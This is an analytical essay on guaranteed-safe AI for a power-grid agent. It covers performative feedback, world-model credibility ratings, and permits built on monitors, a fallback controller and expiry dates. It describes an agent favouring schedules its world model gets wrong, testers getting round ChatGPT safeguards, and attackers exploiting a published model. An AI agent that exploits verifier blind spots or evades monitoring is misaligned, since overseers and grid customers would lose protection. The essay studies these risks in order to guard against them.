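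Retraining can make matters worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore denies them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. This is also a performatively stable point, because the prediction matches the outcomes it causes. Further retraining changes nothing, even though better ECMO might by then save some of these patients.

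Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. When a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, doctors may intervene and prevent it, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. Similarly, if operators prevented blackouts that a grid model had correctly predicted, the model would look too cautious, and its owners might be tempted to make it less cautious.

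Unlike these medical models, the grid's world model predicts the result of each possible action, so it can stay accurate when the agent changes which actions it takes. Balcarcel and colleagues call the medical version of this "prediction under intervention" and recommend it, but note that it needs trial data or strong assumptions about unmeasured factors. The agent's choices can still keep some of the grid model's errors out of the records. If the model wrongly predicts that a wind farm will fail in strong winds, the agent will switch the farm off whenever the wind is strong, and the team will never see that the prediction was wrong.

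### What happens to earlier validation evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that test drives may stop being good evidence of a driverless car's safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Even accurate records from the test drives might not show this, because other drivers would not yet have had time to adapt.

Similarly, a factory might have always cut its demand on difficult winter evenings because its managers feared an outage, but stop doing so after a few years without trouble under the agent. The model would then overestimate how much the factory would cut its demand on the next such evening, and the agent's good record would have caused the error. If habits had changed so much that only the last two of ten flawless years counted, the 95% confidence limit on the chance of a model error in a year would rise from 26% to about 78%.

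Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI is likely to create new situations. They present this as a weakness of relying on tests alone, but a shift also weakens the measurements used to validate the world model. Their definition of a world model implies that it should cover people's reactions too, but it is hard to show that a particular model does.

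Some people will deliberately adapt to the model. Perdomo and colleagues discuss loan applicants who learn a bank's criteria and change their details to pass. On the grid, a battery owner might learn that the verifier demands extra backup whenever a certain line is nearly full, then help fill the line to be paid for relieving it. An attacker might learn that the model assumes at most a tenth of all chargers will switch on together, and take control of a fifth of them. Publishing the model makes this easier, but keeping it secret would make it harder for outsiders to check the safety argument, and the ability to check it is one of the main attractions of guaranteed-safe AI.

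The theory fits the battery owner better than the attacker. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) analyzes a case where people weigh the benefit of a better score against the cost of changing their details, and doubling that cost halves how much they change. A regulator can therefore reduce the battery owner's response by making it more expensive. But someone who wants a blackout for political reasons may accept almost any cost, and a small change in the model could lead them to a completely different attack.

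### Modelling the response

The most direct remedy is to include people's reactions in the model. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (Hirth, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. It simulates 100 German homes on a local network, half with a car that charges at up to 11 kilowatts and can sell power back. Each owner minimises their electricity bill. With hourly prices fixed at their 2025 values, all the cars charge in the cheapest hours, and the network's peak rises by 260%, even after allowing for the extra electricity the cars use.

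Millions of cars charging in a cheap hour would make that hour more expensive. Hirth therefore calculated prices as a fixed point, where the charging they cause produces those same prices. The cars then spread out over more hours, and the peak rises by only 5%. Of the 38 simulation studies he reviewed, 34 held prices constant. For the grid team, a model without this feedback would be far too pessimistic, and the verifier would reject many good plans.

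The result depends on who else responds and how. Hirth assumes that cars are spread evenly across the country and that electricity retailers correctly anticipate what their customers' cars will do, though he mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers currently don't. If the same density of cars exists in only a quarter of local networks, the national price reacts less and the peak rises by about three quarters. In another study he describes, price feedback reduced the national charging peak, but cars still added up to 40 gigawatts in single hours. His own price curve comes from 2025 data, and cars, batteries and solar farms might alter it by changing the market, as Lucas would have predicted.

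Modelling how people respond therefore replaces one assumption about them with another. The new assumption is usually better, but someone has to validate it too, and the data needed for that don't exist until many people are using the system.

A team that doubts its model of how people will respond can instead use a bounding model, which includes every possible reaction. If the set contains them all, the guarantee holds under any feedback, and the team doesn't have to find a fixed point. But the set has to cover what people might buy as well as what they might do. If the agent makes charging so cheap that the number of chargers doubles, a limit based on today's chargers will be wrong by a factor of two.

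### Staged use and limited influence

Regulators could introduce the agent gradually and validate the model again at each stage, using data from the world in which people are reacting to the agent. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not, although such trials can be slow and expensive. Regulators could randomly assign regions of the grid in the same way. Comparing regions with and without the agent matters because the specification counts only blackouts that the agent causes. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case of deploying no model, so it can't define the effect of deployment. However, regions on one grid share the same frequency, so a fault that the agent caused in one region could also affect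 the regions without it.

Small trials can also mislead about large-scale use. In Hirth's simulations with fixed prices, the local peak fell slightly while only a few homes had price-responsive cars. It exceeded its original level once they reached 5–10% of homes, and kept rising. A team that stopped its trial at 3% would have reported an improvement. Testing one neighbourhood at full density could instead overstate the peak. A single neighbourhood is too small to move the national price, so the team would see the large peak that occurs when prices are fixed, even if a national rollout would cause almost none. A trial of a few months would also miss reactions that take years, such as drivers getting used to driverless cars.

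Few developers do even the simpler task of monitoring a model after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

The team could also give less weight to data that the agent has influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes this as a partial remedy for AI systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. This works while some decisions remain independent of the agent. Once the agent schedules the whole grid, it influences the data from every half hour, and the team would have only old records that no longer describe the grid.

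Limiting the agent's influence is more reliable. In the 3 a.m. example, if the operator lets only half the chargers follow the forecast, the sensitivity falls from 1.5 to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so retraining converges. Demand on the first night is 27.5 gigawatts instead of 35, so there is no new peak. The operator needs only an upper limit on how strongly car owners respond, not a good model of them. However, fewer cars charge when electricity is cheap, and a model limited to no influence at all would be useless, even though it would keep all its validation evidence.

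### Where fixed-point guarantees apply

Mahrous and Di Pietro study whether prediction ranges can stay valid when people react to them. They use conformal prediction, which uses a fresh sample of data to set a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their sensitivity measure, $L$, is the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If $L$ is below 1, a team can retrain until the model is nearly stable and then set the range with new data gathered under that model. If that model is within a distance $d$ of the stable one, the chance that the range contains the true value when the stable model is in use is at most $Ld$ below the target.

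Feedback also multiplies the data required by about $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 when $L$ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid ranges for every such system unless its ranges include every possible outcome. The proof compares two worlds that give almost the same data under any model. At their stable points, one world nearly always produces a 1 and the other nearly always a 0, but the team cannot reliably determine which world it is in from any finite sample.

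These results are strong for a young field. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) reported no earlier work on controlling risk in this setting. But the results are designed for targets like 95%. If $L$ is 0.5, keeping the shortfall below 1 in 175 million would require $d$, the distance to the stable model, to be about 1 in 88 million, and nobody could measure it that precisely.

Fixed-point results suit predictions that people use often, where each error does little harm and people respond gradually. Forecasting ordinary electricity demand is a good example, because the operator can see whether the forecasts settle and correct them if they don't. The assumptions are less realistic elsewhere. For example, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times gives the same distribution of data, which isn't true of drivers still getting used to driverless cars. *Performative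 Learning Theory* (2026) uses a more general assumption, that the next data depend on the current data as well as the model. This suits car charging better, because a car that charged last night needs less tonight. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, which is more natural because two sets of parameters can give the same predictions.

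None of these extensions protects the grid while the model is converging. With a $\lambda$ of 0.9, retraining in the 3 a.m. example would eventually settle, but demand on the first night would still be 29 gigawatts instead of the 20 forecast. If the network could carry only 27 at that hour, customers would lose power before the operator had any new data to learn from. The point at which the model settles may also be harmful, as in the ECMO example.

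### Does any credibility scheme rate this?

Neither the PCMM nor V&V 40 has a row for how people respond to the model's use. As with schedules chosen by an optimiser, V&V 40's relevance factor comes closest, since a reviewer could insist that the tests include people who are used to the agent. In medicine, Balcarcel and colleagues note that the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI doesn't require developers to report how predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect a model's later performance. The yearly checks in the European rules for driverless cars could reveal such changes, but they are a condition of approval, not part of the simulator's rating.

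A maturity profile could include such a row, with levels like these.

| Level | Evidence about how people respond |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team assumes that nobody will react |
| 1 | The team has listed who might react and how, including attackers |
| 2 | Randomised trials have measured the reaction at small scale, and the team has justified extending it to full scale |
| 3 | Independent reviewers have validated the model with data gathered at full scale, after people have had time to adapt |

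No team could earn a rating of 3 before deployment, so a regulator who required one would never approve a new system. The rating would also have to drop back to 2 whenever the agent took control of many more devices or began to behave very differently, because the data would again describe the grid as it was before the change.

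## What could a high rating license?

A regulator who receives a valid proof and a row of 3s could grant a full licence, treat the profile as a record of careful work, or let the agent run only where the evidence is good, with something else to protect the grid when it isn't. This last option, conditional permission, has the strongest argument. But most of the protection would come from monitoring and from a fallback that doesn't use the world model, and the profile would mainly help the regulator write the conditions.

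### Three arguments about a top profile

The argument for a full licence has two premises, that the verifier has proved the agent keeps the modelled risk under 1 in 10,000 and that a model with top ratings is accurate enough to stand in for the grid. If both are true, the limit holds on the real grid too.

The best case for this argument is that regulators already accept something similar. They approve aircraft software because its makers followed graded rules for development and testing, without anyone measuring the software's failure rate. A regulator who insisted on proof of an error rate of 1 in 175 million half hours would have to refuse every new system, including some that are safer than what they replace. Nobody asks human operators for a proof either, though they plan with models that haven't been validated for conditions near collapse.

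The comparison with human operators is fair, but it supports only the claim that the agent may be no worse than present practice. This is much weaker than the 1 in 10,000 claim, and even it is doubtful, because the agent, unlike the operators, searches thousands of schedules and favours the ones its model gets wrong. The premise about accuracy is also false under the PCMM's own criteria, because a team can earn a 3 for validation by measuring a large error well.

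One argument is that a profile only records diligence, because its ratings grade the work behind a model. Careful people can still leave out the mechanism that matters, and nobody has measured how often top-rated models turn out to be wrong. On this view, a row of 3s should not increase the regulator's trust in the proof. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia supports this, since the engineer who ran the damage formula was certified.

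This argument is right that the ratings don't give an error rate, but they are still useful to the regulator. A 3 for solution verification makes large numerical errors unlikely. A 0 in any row is a good reason to refuse permission, though a 3 is not enough reason to grant it. The records behind a validation rating also list the conditions in which the team compared the model with the grid.

Those records are the starting point for conditional permission. This argument needs three things to be true:

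1. In the conditions on record, the team knows roughly how large the model's errors are.
2. Instruments can show in time that the grid has left those conditions, or that one of the model's assumptions has failed.
3. Something that doesn't depend on the model can then keep the grid safe.

If so, the regulator can rely on the agent within the conditions without knowing how the model behaves outside them. Regulators have given this kind of permission before. EPA approved waste only from sites whose controls it had checked, and European authorities approve driverless cars only within limits the manufacturer declares.

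### What the proponents reply

If Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies to the complexity objection fully succeeded, they would rescue the argument for a full licence.

One reply is to put the model's uncertainty into the proof. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that its model omits some mechanism through which the agent would cause a blackout in one year out of ten. That possibility alone adds

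$$0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

to the yearly risk, which is ten times the limit, so the verifier should reject the agent. This is an honest result, and better than leaving the doubt out. But no measurement produced the 1%. It is the team's own judgement, and a team that wants approval has a reason to write 0.05% instead.

Ratings could help here if somebody followed up on many top-rated models and measured the share that had a serious omission. The regulator could then use that share in place of the team's figure. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%, as this example requires, the follow-up would need to find no serious omissions in about 3,000 top-rated models, which is probably more than exist.

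Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This partly answers the objection that chaos makes modelling hopeless in principle. But the verifier has to be right about every plan the agent might submit, while an attacker needs to be right about only one and can choose an easy one. Someone who wants a blackout can cut a dozen power lines without being able to predict how the grid's frequency will fall. A capable AI system can also correct its plan as it sees the results, so it might succeed with a fairly poor model.

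Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be wrong, as those of grid planners in the western United States were in 1996. The reply works best as an argument for monitoring, because engineers can check an assumption with instruments only if someone has written it down.

### Dickson's critique and the answers to it

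When Nora Ammann, now director of the Safeguarded AI programme, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she considered Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification one of the two most substantive critiques she knew of. Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world are always proofs about simplified and uncertain representations of it. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain design faults, but they proved nothing about whether the landing would succeed or a transistor would fail.

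Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but answers that a bounding model can be true without being exact. She says that, for the same reason, the modeller doesn't need the complete data on the system's starting state that Dickson thinks would be unobtainable.

The answer is correct, but the uncertainty increases the backup needed. On the afternoon of the 2019 power cut, Britain's operator could not directly monitor about 4 gigawatts of wind and solar power. A bounding model could allow for any output from those generators, but without better information the verifier would have to plan for losing all of it at once, which is four times the backup the operator held.

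Dickson also objects that proponents promise a failure rate of zero, and says that rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable aim. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, replied that the approach doesn't rely on a zero failure rate, because the specification can itself set a probability of harm, as the grid agent's limit does. The two sides are therefore closer than the word "guaranteed" suggests, though a limit of 1 in 10,000 still has to hold outside the model.

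They disagree more about which problems are suitable. Ammann thinks the approach fits subjects that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids. She thinks it fits less well where outcomes depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Demand from electric car owners can quickly stop averaging out. If each of a million owners independently has a 10% chance of charging at a given moment, total demand is about 700 megawatts and rarely differs from that by more than about 4. If they all respond to the same low price, demand could be anything up to 7,000 megawatts.

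The gap is wide in biology. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it is safe. Ammann answers that it would be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling each pair of viral and cell-surface proteins within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. She admits that this would also block some useful gene therapies. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, commented on Ammann's post that he had proposed something simpler, a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This is much more practical, but the board would have to know which sequences are safe.

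Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. For the grid, these could show that the agent is running the software the verifier checked, but someone would still have to test whether a solar farm disconnects at the voltage listed in the model.

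In a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the guaranteed-safe paper took shape, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed problems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. He likes run-time monitoring but says it would be pointless if you believed you had a guarantee.

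He is right that a regulator who asks for monitoring no longer believes that the model is certainly correct. But the proof can still be useful, because it shows what follows if the model's assumptions hold, and the monitor checks some of those assumptions. His demand for a demonstration is a bigger problem, because neither side has one for a system as large as a grid.

### A conditional permission for the grid agent

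Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the system if they appear. Since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. A driverless car's backup would have to meet a shorter specification and would rely on weaker assumptions about the road. They also suggest letting the AI system run for a fixed period, after which it stops unless the verifier approves it again.

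The table applies this to the grid. The figures are illustrative.

| Condition | What the permit might say | How the profile helps |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The agent runs only when the combination of demand, weather and line outages resembles at least 30 recorded half hours | The validation records show which combinations the team has tested |
| Run-time monitors | Operators compare each power station's response with the model after every dip in frequency, and count the chargers that start in the same minute | The representation and physics ratings point to the model's simplifications, and the uncertainty rating to whether anyone knows which inputs matter most |
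| Fallback controller | Operators switch to a preset schedule with backup for twice the largest single loss, and automatic disconnection of customers stays in place | Not at all, since the fallback has to work however bad the model is |
| Expiry date | Permission ends after six months, or sooner if the agent, its objective or the number of devices it controls changes much | The validation records show how old the measurements are |
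| Withdrawal | One measurement outside the model's stated limits suspends the agent until independent reviewers have explained it | The validation records show whether the team stated its limits in advance |

The operating conditions have to cover combinations of circumstances, not each one separately, and operators have to use instruments rather than the world model to check whether those conditions are met.

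Ammann describes a way for the fallback to make the proof easier, called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller, here the agent, proposes an action. The verifier doesn't check whether the agent would keep the grid safe for ever. It checks whether a simpler baseline controller could still rescue the grid after the action. If $M(s,a)$ is the set of states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ is the set of states from which the baseline controller can recover, the agent may act only if

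$$M(s,a) \subseteq R.$$

If its next action would fail this test, the baseline controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The verifier only has to check a step or two ahead, so model errors have less time to build up. This design is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that proofs will cover only short periods, because short periods are all it needs.

A half-hourly check works better for some grid problems than others. Battery charge and evening demand change little in half an hour, but in 1996 the western American grid began to break up about 75 seconds after generators started to fail, long before the next check would have run. The set $R$ also depends on a model's prediction of which states the baseline controller can rescue. An error about steam plants would make $R$ too large, and the verifier would then approve actions from which the grid could not recover.

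Monitors also can't respond fast enough to some failures. In August 2019 Britain lost about 1,130 megawatts of generation within roughly a second of the lightning strike, faster than any switch to a preset schedule. Protection against such sudden losses has to be in place already, as backup and automatic relays. But monitors can catch some problems earlier. An automatic comparison with the developer's simulations might have revealed the instability at the Hornsea 1 wind farm ten minutes before the strike, in time for the operator to hold more backup.

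The regulator has to set the error threshold for suspending the agent in advance, because the people who lose money when it stops have an incentive to explain away large errors. Suppose the team checks one prediction every half hour, and the permit requires suspension after any error so large that a correct model would make it only 1 time in 1,000. A correct model would then cause 17 or 18 suspensions a year. If errors are normally distributed, reducing this to about one a year requires a threshold of about four standard deviations, and single errors smaller than that would not trigger a suspension.

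The profile doesn't provide the numbers that would tie these conditions to the limit. Let $f$ be the expected number of model errors per year that would black out the country if nothing intervened, and $p$ the chance that the monitors and the fallback fail to stop one. If half the risk allowance goes to errors in the model, the regulator needs

$$f\,p \le \frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

A new agent has no record, so a cautious regulator might assume one such error a year. Then $p$ can be at most 1 in 20,000, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 drills without a failure. At ten minutes each, a single test rig could finish them in about 14 months. If the agent had run for ten years without a dangerous error, the team could conclude that $f$ is below about 0.3, and fewer than 20,000 drills would be enough.

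This is far more achievable than 30,000 years of flawless predictions. But the drills have to resemble the errors that will occur, and nobody can draw a fair sample of errors that nobody has thought of. The monitors and the fallback might also fail for the same reason as the model, for instance if all three relied on the same wrong list of generator settings. So the regulator would have reason to trust $p$ for the kinds of error in the drills, but much less for other kinds.

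The expiry date also weakens one of the attractions of guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to do the laborious work on specifications and verification methods once and then verify each new AI system with little effort. Ammann says the same about reusing a world model. The team could keep its equations and tested code, but for each new agent it would have to repeat the search for schedules the model gets wrong.

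### Who gives the ratings

The PCMM requires independent review at level 3, but the people who know an element best usually belong to the team being assessed. A rating of 3 on every element is therefore at best a self-assessment that outsiders have checked.

That matters less while a team uses the scores for planning. A low score then does the team little harm and may even help it get money for more tests. If a top profile brought a licence, a low score could end the whole project. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target, as a danger for safety specifications, and it applies equally to ratings.

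The team could raise its scores without lying. Level 3 concerns the "important" outputs, and the team has a lot of influence over which outputs count as important. It could also describe the application domain more narrowly, or choose reviewers who share its assumptions. The regulator can make this harder by choosing the reviewers and by asking for the profile before telling the team which scores it needs. Reviewers would also need access to the agent, since they can't otherwise find out which of the model's errors the agent seeks out. Even with these measures, the team will probably fill in the profile less honestly if it determines whether the project goes ahead than if it is only used for planning.

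AI companies have accepted some outside evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with about 100 staff, has found major safety gaps in every leading AI model it has tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its testers got round the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

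But the institute depends on the companies for access to their models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in 2026 the institute was still getting models before release under voluntary agreements. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By September, the institute wrote, Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, later said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all.

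These evaluators test AI systems, not world models, but a grid regulator would have the same problem. If the agent's owner can end the reviewers' access, they can end the review when it goes badly. To deal with this, the permit could require the agent to be suspended whenever the reviewers lose access to it, to the world model or to the operators' measurements.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

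The UK programme might have provided the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, but it has moved away from physical systems. Dalrymple, then the director, explained the first change in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme had been about to choose a team to develop AI systems suited to its tools, but he had come to think it would probably choose nobody. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he thought developers would soon build most of what he needed anyway. ARIA stopped the selection and later moved £18 million from that work to the mathematical tools for modelling and proof.

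The next change affected the grid more directly. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects in which AI systems would have controlled real physical processes under quantitative guarantees. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's page, the plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and the pace of progress proved that assumption wrong. ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stays on as technical adviser. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

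Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, since a program's behaviour follows from its code far more exactly than a grid's follows from any model. Proofs about software still need assumptions about what attackers can do and whether the hardware works. But they don't require predicting the weather or car owners' habits, so the question of how far to trust the world model is much smaller. Some of the work could still help the grid. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations, which once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. That would make it harder for an attacker to take control of equipment, regardless of how accurate the grid model is.

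In January 2026 Dalrymple told *The Guardian* that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science to make sure of it is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", as quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides, which might be possible in time. He was talking about AI systems in general rather than world models, but controlling the damage from a system that nobody can show to be reliable is closer to a permit with monitors and a fallback than to a full licence.

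ARIA is letting the existing physical projects run to their planned end and may extend a few. Those projects probably include SAGEflex, the Oxford project on coordinating cars, heat pumps and batteries. It set out to produce safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for designing and comparing controllers for these devices. Those would give a grid regulator something to test an agent against, but not measurements from a grid near collapse.
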